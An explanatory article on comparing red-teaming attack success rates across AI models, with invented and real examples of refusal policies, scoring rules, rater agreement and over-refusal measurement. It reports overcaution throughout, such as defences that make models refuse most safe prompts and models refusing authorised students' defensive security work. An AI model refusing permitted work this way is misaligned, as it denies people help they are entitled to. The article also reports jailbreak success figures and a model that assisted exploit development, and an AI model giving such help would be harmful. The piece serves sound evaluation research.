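# Comparing red-teaming failure rates across AI models with different refusal policies

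## What an attack success rate measures and what a comparison assumes

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI model, or a service built on one, to find out whether an attacker can make it misbehave. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice from military war games through cybersecurity to AI. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had a background in one of those fields. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a leading hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines the term as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". This definition doesn't require testers to count successful attacks, but they now routinely report how often their attacks succeed,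 and readers use the figures to decide which model is safer.

Suppose testers give the same 200 harmful requests to two invented language models, Strict and Permissive, with one try per request. Strict fails on 12 of them, or 6%, and Permissive fails on 76, or 38%. Concluding that Strict is safer, perhaps six times safer, requires several assumptions that these percentages can't establish. One is that the two developers want their models to refuse the same things, which is not true here.

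### Goals, attempts and judges

A refusal policy is the set of requests that a developer intends its model to decline, fully or partly. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes refusals ranging from brief, unexplained denials to longer replies that give reasons, suggest an alternative or criticise the request.

A goal is one harmful thing that an attacker wants from the model, however many times the attacker tries to get it. An attempt is one try at a goal, which produces one response or one conversation. The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. The attack success rate is the share of goals for which the judge counted at least one response as a success.

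An attack success rate is usually the fraction of goals that the attackers met, although the name misleadingly suggests the fraction of attacks that worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a position paper by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, points out this mismatch. If testers make five attempts at each of ten goals and exactly one attempt at each goal succeeds, they have succeeded on 20% of attempts and 100% of goals.

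Real exercises can show gaps of this kind on a much larger scale. In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute ran a month-long public challenge against 22 models. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes, so about 3.4% of attempts worked. The challenge had only 44 target behaviours, however, which makes at most 968 pairings of a behaviour with a model, and 62,000 successes come to an average of 64 per pairing. An attempt rate of 3.4% is therefore compatible with attackers having met every goal on every model. (It does not prove that they did, since the successes may have piled up on the weaker models.)

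The two ways of counting give the same result for Strict and Permissive because each goal got a single attempt, so their 6% and 38% are one-shot rates. A best-of-K rate counts a goal as met if at least one of K attempts succeeds, so it can be far higher for the same model.

The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded deserves some suspicion. It may be a human reader, a program that searches for refusal phrases, a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, or another language model with written instructions. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers from major conferences. Of these, 66 report an attack success rate, 23 give no definition of harm, and five develop their own definition. Most of the others take a definition from an earlier paper or rely on the one implied by the judge model.

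The choice of judge can determine whether an output counts as a successful attack, even when the output is trivial. When an attacker asked one model for fake news, it wrote a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that the headline was false. A program that checks only for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack, while a human reader may see nothing that could plausibly hurt anyone. When Wan and colleagues ran eight automated judges on identical outputs, two of the judges ranked two models in opposite orders of vulnerability.

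### The threat model behind the number

Chouldechova and colleagues use a threat model, a concept from computer security, to define what an attack success rate measures. Its three components are what counts as success (s), which goals matter (D) and what the attacker may do (C).

The success criterion, s, is the correct verdict on a response. It is 1 if the response is the kind of behaviour the testers set out to catch and 0 if it is not. Where a company policy or a regulation settles the matter, s is the ruling an expert on that policy or regulation would give. Testers use the judge as a stand-in for this ideal verdict because they can run it thousands of times. A criterion can be precise without being good. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus", which a program could check without error even though the word has nothing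 to do with safety.

The goal distribution, D, is the population of harmful requests that the test goals represent, including how common each kind of request is. If D is the harmful requests that users send to a deployed service, a difference in rates describes something that happens in real use. Often D is less clearly defined, because someone simply wrote a list of goals. Such a list may be a much harder test for one kind of harm than for another, and nobody has calibrated the difficulty between them.

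The conditions, C, cover the attacker's constraints, resources and information, such as whether the attacker gets one message or a long conversation, and whether the attack was developed on the target model or carried over from a different one. These details alone can change a ranking. *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report (Conley and Chang, 2026), found that the same models ranked in a different order in single-turn and multi-turn tests.

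Once all three are fixed there is a definite quantity to measure:

α = Pr[ s(R, P) = 1 ]

Here P is a goal drawn at random from D, and R is the model's response when someone attacks it in pursuit of P under conditions C. This α is the estimand, the true quantity in a defined population that a measured rate is meant to estimate. Testers cannot observe it. What they can do is take n goals, run the attacks, let the judge J give each response a 0 or a 1, and average:

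attack success rate = (1/n) × Σ J(Rᵢ, Pᵢ)

For the invented model Strict, that is 12/200, or 0.06. How close this is to Strict's α depends on what population the 200 goals represent and how faithfully J follows s. If nobody specified s, D and C, α has no definite value.

A July 2026 evaluation by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, shows how much the components matter. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese company Z.ai and specifies most of a threat model. In its test of malicious cyber requests, an attack succeeded if grader models scored the response as fully compliant. The goals were 30 requests, each with a plainly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. The attacker had a single turn and, in one version of the test, the most effective of 30 publicly available jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's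 safeguards.

GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests, with or without the jailbreak. CAISI then gave it ten agentic tasks that involved developing software exploits over as many as 300 turns, without the overtly malicious framing, and it refused none of them. The two tests used the same model but different goals and conditions, and a reader who saw only one of the results would misjudge how the model responds to offensive cyber work.

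Kaur (2026) concludes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends on the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling as well as the model, so it is not a property of the model itself. Changing any of these other factors can change the rate even if the model stays the same. On this view, "Strict has a failure rate of 6%" is shorthand that leaves out most of what a reader would need to compare the figure with another.

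### When two rates support a conclusion

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim that people tend to confuse when comparing rates. A descriptive claim summarises what happened in the test, such as that the judge marked 12 failures for Strict and 76 for Permissive. An inferential claim extends the result to a wider population, such as that Permissive would also fail more often on new goals of the same kind under the same conditions. "Strict is safer than Permissive" is an evaluative claim, which depends both on the inference being correct and on the rate being a sensible indicator of safety.

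They explain the difference with a hypothetical clinical trial in which 40% of patients on the standard treatment are alive after three years, against 65% on a new one. Reporting those figures is description. Saying that the new treatment would keep more people alive in the wider patient population is inference, which requires at least a test of statistical significance. Calling the new treatment superior is evaluation, and a doctor would first want to know about side effects, and possibly about cost and access. The obvious side effect of training a model to refuse is that it may also refuse harmless requests, which an attack success rate does not measure.

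Now suppose the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one. More patients survive two years than three on almost any treatment, so the new one would have an advantage unrelated to the drug. A larger trial would only estimate the wrong comparison more precisely. No reasonable medical study would do this, but red-teaming studies make the equivalent mistake, for example by comparing a best-of-K rate with a one-shot rate.

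Two conditions follow from this, and together they suffice for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence requires that the two estimands be worth comparing, meaning that the difference between their true values, if known, would be sound evidence for the claim at issue. Measurement validity requires that the measured rates accurately reflect those estimands, so the test goals must represent D, and the judge must follow s without erring more on one model than on the other.

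Both models in the invented pair faced the same goals with one attempt each, and a gap of 64 goals in 200 is too wide to attribute to chance in the choice of goals. The problem is the success criterion, s. If the judge holds each model to its own developer's refusal policy, the two rates have different criteria and therefore different estimands, the same defect as in comparing two-year with three-year survival. If the judge applies one criterion to both, the estimands are the same, but somebody has chosen that criterion, and a reader who would have chosen another has no reason to accept that Strict is safer.

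Chouldechova and colleagues argue that running an identical test on every model is neither sufficient nor necessary for comparable results. A developer may include a public test in the training data for its next model without anyone noticing, and the test then no longer measures the same thing in the old and new versions. Conversely, a study of toxic speech in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but the results can still be comparable if both sets of prompts are based on the same definition of toxic speech.

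*AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by an overlapping group of researchers, concluded that attack success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The later position is less strict and more useful, because evaluators can use it to identify what to fix.

Reports often move from describing a failure rate to evaluating a model in a single line. In September 2025 NIST published findings on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. With a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure of these models responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for US reference models. In the heading above those figures, NIST calls DeepSeek's models "far more susceptible to jailbreaking attacks". That may well be right, because the gap is enormous and refusal policies are least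 likely to differ on overtly malicious requests. But the heading refers to jailbreaking attacks in general, while the figures come from one technique, so the reader has to infer that the result holds for other techniques.

Red-teaming that only looks for flaws does not have to meet these requirements. One reproducible harmful response is enough to show that a failure is possible, and a developer can start fixing it without knowing how often it occurs or whether a competitor's model does worse. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) treats red-teaming and safety benchmarking as separate jobs. Benchmarks make it easy to compare models on a common dataset, while red-teaming takes much more human effort but can find kinds of harm that no dataset covers yet. In one operation, the Microsoft team connected a language model to speech software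 to see whether it could carry out a scam by voice from start to finish.

### How refusal policies distort a ranking

Differences in refusal policy can distort a comparison in three ways. The most direct is that they change what counts as a failure. Some requests are agreed harms, which every compared model's policy forbids, while others are contested requests, which only some of the policies forbid. When Permissive answers a contested request that its developer allows, it is working as intended, but a judge who applies Strict's policy records a successful attack. Readers cannot tell from the raw count of 76 how many of Permissive's failures are of this kind.

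A policy can also change how readily a model refuses requests of any kind. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about biological research, ranging from benign to potentially dangerous, and refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. A model at the upper end of that range will tend to do well on an attack test, as would a program that refused every message. But the model that best separated the prompts by risk, Grok 4.20, ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. *Application*, a chapter on red-teaming as measurement in a textbook from Stanford AIMS Lab, warns against mistaking over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests, for robustness. Strict's 6% could come from good judgement about harm or from a general tendency to refuse, and a test of 200 harmful goals cannot distinguish the two.

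Finally, refusals change where attackers spend their effort. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, observes that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. Human testers who can choose their targets may do the same, so that a model that refuses early faces fewer serious attempts. They may also take its refusals as a challenge and make more attempts against it. Uneven effort does not necessarily change how the models rank. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that effort was uneven in a large public competition where participants could switch freely between models, but that there was no clear correlation between a model's attack success rate and the number of people who attacked it.

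## Choosing whose definition of harm to score against

Permissive's 76 failures include some responses that its developer meant to prevent and others that the developer allows. To separate them, a tester has to know what each refusal policy covers. For real models, the tester can start with the rules that developers publish. These rules may differ because, as Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out, developers decide for themselves which dangerous uses to prohibit.

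### Where published policies agree and differ

Three policies in force in late 2026 show the extent of the overlap: OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026); Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which the policy tracker ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026; and the acceptable use policy that SpaceXSI (2026), the developer of the Grok models, put into effect in August.

All three companies prohibit the sexual exploitation of children and the development of biological and chemical weapons. SpaceXSI covers these weapons in a single line, while Anthropic has a separate clause on making biological or chemical agents more lethal or easier to transmit. A request for help with any of this would break all three policies, so the companies agree that it is harmful.

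The policies differ on sexual content about adults. Anthropic bans all sexually explicit content, including depictions of sex acts and erotic chats. OpenAI bans sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and the exposure of minors to graphic sexual material, but has no general ban on explicit material for adults. In February 2025, its guidelines for model behaviour began to permit written erotica in appropriate contexts (Fortune, 2025). SpaceXSI prohibits undressing real people in images and depicting people's likenesses pornographically, but its policy doesn't mention explicit fiction about invented adults.

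OpenAI is stricter on political campaigning than Anthropic or SpaceXSI. It prohibits campaigning and lobbying, and OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Anthropic prohibits deceiving voters, faking endorsements and disrupting elections, but not campaigning as such. SpaceXSI doesn't mention campaigning. Writing thousands of truthful, openly sponsored emails for a council candidate would therefore break OpenAI's policy but apparently not Anthropic's.

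The policies differ in another way on conventional weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit developing them, but OpenAI also prohibits weapons "procurement" in general, while Anthropic's ban extends only to illegal purchases and evasion of controls. SpaceXSI names only biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons.

These companies can't be ranked from strict to permissive, because Anthropic forbids the most on sexual content and OpenAI forbids the most on campaigning. Which company's model looks worse therefore depends partly on whether a tester adds campaigning goals or erotica to the list. The invented pair is simpler, because Strict's developer forbids everything that Permissive's developer forbids, and more.

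No clause in SpaceXSI's policy names conventional explosives, but the policy's general bans on illegal activity and on critically harming human life could cover a request for help building a bomb. The missing clause is therefore not enough reason to label such a request "allowed."

### From a usage policy to a refusal policy

A company's usage policy covers what customers may do with a service, and it only partly overlaps with the refusal policy, which covers what the model should decline. All three companies forbid people to attack a model's safeguards without permission. Read literally, this rule would make every goal in an unauthorised red-teaming exercise a violation, even a harmless request for a cake recipe. OpenAI also prohibits academic dishonesty, which a model usually can't detect from a request for an essay.

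The opposite mismatch also occurs. Anthropic cautions that its real-time safeguards may block an output even when the user has not broken the policy, so a tester can't infer what a developer forbids from what its service blocks.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, comes closer to a refusal policy. When OpenAI revised it in February 2025, the company intended one section, "Stay in bounds", to cover every reason for its models to refuse a request. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the current edition, dated 29 October 2026, organizes its guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but complained that many of its new examples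 have overdetermined answers and don't teach a reader what OpenAI wants in difficult cases, which are where people labelling red-teaming goals need help.

One model can also have several refusal policies. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) described root-level rules that nobody outside the company can override, and defaults below them, many of which can be changed by businesses building on the model and sometimes by their users. OpenAI can also vary some rules by product or by the user's age. Anthropic lets security and life-science researchers apply for access with adjusted safeguards, and it permits security testing that the owner of a system has authorised. Whether Anthropic's policy forbids a request to probe a server thus depends on whether the server's owner has authorised it, and a goal that leaves this out has no definite label under that policy. CAISI avoided this problem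 in its cyber test of GLM-5.2 by giving every request an explicitly malicious or unauthorised purpose.

None of these documents shows how a model behaves. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI still acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the spec. Red-teaming can measure that gap if the tester scores the model against the spec itself.

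### Three scoring rules

Once testers know what each developer forbids, they can choose which goals to count. Write F for the set of goals on which a model complied with the attacker, and H for the set of goals that count as harmful when scoring that model. Then

attack success rate = |F ∩ H| / |H|

which is the number of counted goals on which the model failed, divided by the number of counted goals. The three common scoring rules differ only in how they choose H.

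Suppose 100 of the 200 goals in the invented test are agreed harms, and the other 100 are contested requests that Strict's developer forbids and Permissive's developer allows. Strict failed on 4 of the agreed harms and 8 of the contested requests. Permissive failed on 6 of the agreed harms and complied with 70 of the contested requests. These are the same 12 and 76 responses as before, with the same verdicts from the judge.

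| Scoring rule (invented example) | Strict | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| One external standard, which here forbids all 200 goals | 12 of 200 = 6% | 76 of 200 = 38% |
| Each model's own policy | 12 of 200 = 6% | 6 of 100 = 6% |
| Agreed harms only | 4 of 100 = 4% | 6 of 100 = 6% |

So Permissive fails about six times as often as Strict, equally often, or one and a half times as often, depending on whose definition of harm we score against. All three results are calculated correctly.

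Scoring every model against one external standard measures how much harmful output an attacker can get in total, where "harmful" means whatever the standard forbids. A school choosing a chatbot for its pupils would want this figure, because it cares whether pupils can obtain erotica, regardless of whether the developer approves of it.

The result also carries the values of whoever wrote the standard. The 38% in the table comes from a standard that happens to coincide with Strict's policy. Suppose instead that the author forbids a share w of the contested requests, and that each model's failures are spread evenly over them. The rates become

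Strict: (4 + 8w) / (100 + 100w)

Permissive: (6 + 70w) / (100 + 100w)

With w at 0.1, Strict fails on 4.4% of the counted goals and Permissive on 11.8%. With w at 0.5, the rates are 5.3% and 27.3%. Across the full range of w, Strict's rate changes little while Permissive's ranges from 6% to 38%, so whoever writes the standard largely decides how wide the gap is. Testers can still use external standards, but they should say who wrote the one they chose and defend its contents.

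Own-policy scoring measures how well a developer's models follow the developer's own rules. This is a fair test of a company that has published its rules, and companies also apply it to themselves. OpenAI, for example, has gathered prompts that test how well its models adhere to each principle in the Model Spec. In the invented example, the two developers do equally well, since each fails on 6% of what it forbids.

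Ranking models by this rule, though, rewards developers for forbidding little. If Strict's developer removed the contested topics from its policy without changing the model, Strict's rate would fall from 6% (12 of 200) to 4% (4 of 100). If Permissive's developer adopted Strict's policy, also without changing the model, Permissive's rate would rise from 6% (6 of 100) to 38% (76 of 200). The wrong denominator makes the problem worse. Dividing Permissive's six violations by all 200 goals gives 3%, which makes Permissive appear twice as safe as Strict even though it complied with 76 requests and Strict complied with 12.

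A failure rate scored against a developer's own policy is close to meaningless without the policy's date, because developers revise their policies, usually for reasons unrelated to how models are scored. In June 2024, Anthropic barred customers from using its models to promote a political candidate, party or issue. In August 2025, it announced that it was revisiting its broad restrictions on campaign and lobbying content, and its current policy has no general ban of that kind. An honest leaflet for a candidate would have counted as a violation under the 2024 policy but would probably pass today, even if the same model wrote the same words. OpenAI lists 14 dated revisions of its usage policies since February 2021.

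Counting only agreed harms is the best of the three rules for comparing how well safeguards hold up. All the models face the same goals, and every developer wanted its model to decline them, so each failure falls short of the developer's own standard. Strict fails on 4% of these goals and Permissive on 6%, a difference of two goals, which chance could easily produce. Most of the original gap came from requests that Permissive's developer never tried to block.

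Testing only the harms that every developer forbids ignores half the list. Those harms tend to be extreme, such as help with nerve agents, and leave out much of what ordinary users run into. Adding models to the comparison can also only shrink the set of harms they all forbid. A test limited to goals that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI all explicitly forbid would drop campaigning, adult erotica and most conventional weapons. In a comparison of twenty models, a single developer with a very short policy could remove most topics from everyone's score.

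Agreed harms are still the safest choice for a headline comparison of robustness, because a critic can't dismiss the result as a difference in taste. Compliance with contested requests belongs beside that result as a separate figure. Strict complied with 8% of them and Permissive with 70%, and a reader who shares the values of Strict's developer can reasonably count that against Permissive.

### When the goals themselves are not harmful

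All three rules assume that a goal labelled as forbidden really is forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of prompts for which this assumption failed. The prompts came from a large study by Chu and colleagues, who tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. They wrote 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 categories of violation drawn from the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Because this external standard combines several developers' rules, a model can fail for breaking a rule that its own developer never adopted.

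The prompts often worked without any attack, which was the first sign of a problem. When Chu and colleagues sent each prompt unaltered and collected one response, the success rate ranged from 0.31 for Llama 2 7B Chat to 0.52 for Vicuna 7B. In some categories, such as adult content and disclosure of AI use, it reached 0.8 to 0.94. Either the models had almost no safeguards in these areas or the prompts contained nothing that a safeguard should block.

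For many prompts it was the latter. One prompt in the adult category asks how the paid subscription model of adult websites works, and another asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues concluded that answering them would not violate the providers' policies under any reasonable reading. Even Anthropic's present ban on explicit content, the strictest of the three described above, would not obviously cover an explanation of how a website charges its subscribers. A model that gave a helpful answer behaved correctly, but the study counted the answer as a successful attack.

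The political category had the same problem, though less obviously. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 0.80 for it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and described this as a failure to uphold OpenAI's explicit ban on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts with the policy text that was probably in force at the time. They found that complying would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, would be borderline for seven, and would clearly not violate it for two. If each prompt carries equal weight, the one clear violation can account for at most 0.10 of the success rate, so more than 0.70 came from requests that OpenAI may not have forbidden.

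Anyone who writes goals can learn from their reasons for calling a prompt borderline. Many of the ten prompts begin with "Can you", which a model may read as a question about its abilities. Two never mention politics, so "campaign emails" could mean marketing emails. The policy was also ambiguous. It banned "facilitating" campaigning, but it is unclear whether giving generic advice to a human campaigner counts. When asked for persuasive phone scripts, Llama 3 wrote a template with blanks for the candidate's name, office and district, which could count as campaign material but would be unlikely to persuade anyone.

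These researchers assigned the labels based on their own close reading, and another reader could reasonably change some of them. One prompt they rated as clearly not a violation was a request for help producing a high volume of social media posts to promote the user's political campaign. They reasoned that the user asked only whether the model could help, and that Llama 3 responded by requesting more information. Because OpenAI's current definition of campaigning emphasizes scaled messaging, a rater applying it might well label that prompt a violation.

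### Labelling the goals and reporting the strata

A tester can avoid most of these problems by deciding how to label responses before running any attacks, starting with a written criterion for each policy in the comparison. Each criterion should give the date of the policy text, the product and settings under test, the kind of user the attacker is pretending to be, and how much help counts as a violation. A developer may want its model to answer part of a request and withhold the rest, and OpenAI distinguishes between categories that require refusal and those that call for a "safe completion". A criterion that lists only forbidden topics would count the intended partial answer as a failure.

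Next, several people independently label every goal against every policy. They judge whether a response that fully met the goal would break the policy, not whether they personally find the goal harmful. Four labels are enough: forbidden, allowed, borderline, and not addressed by the policy. The raters should assign them before seeing any model's response. In the political audit, some labels relied on Llama 3's replies, which confuses whether a policy allows a request with how good one answer to it was.

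Chouldechova and colleagues recommend choosing prompts so that a response that complies with them meets the success criterion. This means rewriting or dropping borderline goals. For example, "Can you help with campaign emails?" becomes usable once it names the candidate, the audience and the number of emails, and asks the model to write them.

The raters will still disagree on some goals, and the tester should report how often. Raw agreement is easy to read but flatters the raters, since two people guessing at random would agree on many goals. Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the case of two raters:

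κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of goals on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure for larger groups of raters.

In the invented example, suppose two raters label the 200 goals against Permissive's policy, using only "forbidden" and "allowed" for simplicity. Both choose "forbidden" for 90 goals and "allowed" for 86. They disagree on the other 24, with each rater choosing "forbidden" for 12 of them. Observed agreement is 176/200, or 0.88. Each rater chose "forbidden" for 102 goals, or 51%, so chance agreement is 0.51² + 0.49², about 0.50, and kappa is 0.76. Many researchers would call that good. A third person then labels 10 of the 24 disputed goals "forbidden" and 14 "allowed",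 which gives the 100 agreed harms and 100 contested requests used above.

Those 24 disputed goals matter more than one would expect from the kappa. Suppose Permissive complied with 16 of them, 4 that the third person ruled forbidden and 12 ruled allowed, and Strict complied with one of each. If the tester leaves out all the disputed goals, Permissive fails on 2 of 90 agreed harms (2.2%) and Strict on 3 of 90 (3.3%), so Permissive does slightly better. If the tester counts every disputed goal as forbidden, Permissive fails on 18 of 114 (15.8%) and Strict on 5 of 114 (4.4%). The published 6% and 4% depend on one person's rulings. Reporting the rates both without the disputed goals and with all of them counted as forbidden requires no extra testing and shows readers how much those rulings matter.

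Disagreement also varies by subject. Chouldechova and colleagues draw on a study by Feffer and colleagues, which uses the term "dissentive risks" for complex or contested outcomes, such as stereotyping and hate speech. Raters may agree on almost every nerve-agent request but split repeatedly on whether a joke demeans a group. A single average would hide that difference, so the tester should report agreement for each topic. Recording why raters split also helps, because the developer may be able to settle how to read the policy, while the tester needs to rewrite any goal that raters interpret differently.

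The last step is to publish failure rates by stratum, where each stratum contains the goals that the same set of developers forbids. Two models need at most three strata: goals that both policies forbid, goals that only the first forbids, and goals that only the second forbids. In general, k models need up to 2ᵏ − 1, so OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI could produce seven. If a policy's silence counts as not forbidding, the topics above already fill four of them: child exploitation (all three), designing conventional weapons (OpenAI and Anthropic), adult erotica (Anthropic alone) and honest mass campaigning (OpenAI alone). Comparing many models creates too many strata to manage, so a tester can instead group goals by how many of the policies forbid them.

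Strict failed on 4 of the 100 agreed harms and complied with 8 of the 100 contested requests, while Permissive failed on 6 and complied with 70. Readers can use these four counts to reconstruct all three rows of the table, or reweight the two groups to match a different population of requests. The tester should also publish each goal's label, so that readers who disagree with a label can change it and recalculate, but withhold the text of the dangerous goals.

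## Measuring refusals of harmless requests alongside successful attacks

A program that answers every message with "I can't help with that" has an attack success rate of 0%. It would beat Strict, which failed on 4% of the agreed harms, and Permissive, which failed on 6%. It would score 0% under all three scoring rules, because they count only harmful goals. A tester has to send harmless requests as well, and record how many the program refuses, to find out that it is useless.

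Some real safeguards come close to this program. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added 11 published defences to six open models and tested them on XSTest, a public set of safe prompts with alarming wording and unsafe prompts that resemble them. With no added defence, Google's Gemma 2 9B failed to refuse 11% of the unsafe prompts. With Self-Defend, which makes the model examine a request before answering it, Gemma refused all the unsafe prompts but also flatly refused more than half of the safe ones. A ranking by attack success rate would show only the improvement from 11% to zero.

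### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

A model's over-refusal rate depends heavily on which harmless requests the tester picks. Almost any model will convert a recipe to metric units, so a test full of such requests will show almost no over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues found consistently more over-refusal on XSTest's safe prompts than on 1,000 ordinary queries from real users.

How often a model refuses harmless requests can depend heavily on which prompts are used to test it. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One of them, an Indian model called Airavata, refused 0.62% of the harmless prompts in BOLD, a set drawn from Wikipedia text about different groups of people, but 40.70% of those in OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts superficially resemble unsafe instructions. Yet it refused only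 1.56% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which is also designed to provoke wrongful refusals. A low over-refusal rate on one set of tricky prompts therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

The best way to find harmless requests for a particular comparison is to write a counterpart to each harmful goal, changing what makes the goal forbidden and as little else as possible. For example, if a goal asks for a letter threatening a tenant with violence unless she moves out, the counterpart could ask for a letter warning her of court action unless she pays her rent. Both are stern letters from a landlord, so a model that refuses both is probably reacting to the topic or the tone. Raters should then label the counterparts against every policy in the comparison, as they did the goals, and the tester should drop any that a policy forbids.

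Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of risks to national security and public safety, pairs each adversarial prompt with a benign one on a similar topic. For example, it might pair a request for a plan to repeat a crime with a request for a historical account of that crime.

Sharing a topic is not enough if the harmless prompts differ in style. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, present a benchmark of 542 biology prompts written by 15 experts for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Of these, 144 are harmless, and they cover 24 themes. Ten of the themes are deliberately close to the boundary, with benign or commonly known information about subjects such as bioweapons. But the harmless prompts are generally shorter, less creative and more conceptual than the harmful ones. A model could therefore do well partly by treating long, practical questions as dangerous, and would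 then fail a biologist with a long, practical question about something safe. (Some of the harmless themes, such as molecular biology techniques, do include detailed practical questions.)

Testers can also collect harmless requests from people doing legitimate work that sounds dangerous. At the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 conversations between these students and three models from 2024, and counted refusals in 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the time, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. These counts include both outright refusals and vague answers that avoided practical detail.

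The type of task mattered even more than the model. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs, so a test made up only of log questions would have found no over-refusal. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts. They also refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were on the defending team or had authorisation, compared with 11.6% of requests without such statements. When the researchers rewrote the prompts without these statements, the models refused 13.7% of the same tasks.

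It is debatable how many of these refusals were mistakes. The researchers knew that every student had permission, but nothing in the requests proved it, since an attacker could send the same question with the same claim to be a defender. No model can refuse a harmful request and answer a harmless one if the two are identical, so a fair harmless counterpart has to contain evidence that it is harmless. The competition data show what legitimate users experience better than they show how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. They also include no harmful requests, so they can't show whether the model that refused most was any safer.

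### Separating discrimination from caution

Suppose a tester writes a harmless counterpart to each of the 100 agreed harms in the invented example. Strict refuses 30 of these and Permissive refuses 5. The tester can then use signal detection theory to separate each model's ability to recognize harm from its general tendency to refuse.

The theory needs two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, which is the over-refusal rate under another name. If every harmful request that the model doesn't refuse counts as a successful attack, the attack success rate is 1 − H. (Partial answers make this less tidy.)

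We can assume that the model scores each request by how harmful it appears and refuses when the score exceeds a threshold, t. We also assume that the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow normal curves with the same spread, but that harmful requests have a higher average. If we set the harmless average at 0 and measure in standard deviations, the harmful average is d′ (pronounced "d prime"), the distance between the two averages. When d′ is large, the curves overlap little and the scores separate the two kinds of request well.

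Nobody outside the model sees these scores, but we can work backwards from the refusal rates. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. F is the share of the harmless curve above t, which gives z(F) = −t. H is the share of the harmful curve above t, which gives z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

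d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The threshold has its own measure, the criterion:

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The criterion c equals t − d′/2, the signed distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two averages. At c = 0, the model makes both kinds of error equally often. It leans towards refusing when c is negative and towards answering when c is positive.

| Invented example | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
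| Strict | 96% | 30% | 2.28 | −0.61 |
| Permissive | 94% | 5% | 3.20 | 0.05 |
| Program that refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | −2.58 |

The program in the last row cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Its row needs a small correction because z(1) is infinite. A common correction is to add half a case to each count and one case to each total, so that 100 out of 100 becomes 100.5 out of 101. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses this correction to measure how well models predict their own refusals.

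Permissive is considerably better than Strict at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, even though it fails on more of the requests agreed to be harmful. Strict makes up for being worse at telling them apart by using a lower threshold for refusal. If Permissive's developer lowered its threshold until it also refused 30% of the harmless requests, the theory predicts that it would fail on only 0.4% of the harmful ones, a tenth of Strict's rate. If Strict's developer raised its threshold until it refused only 5% of the harmless requests, Strict would fail on about 26% of the harmful ones.

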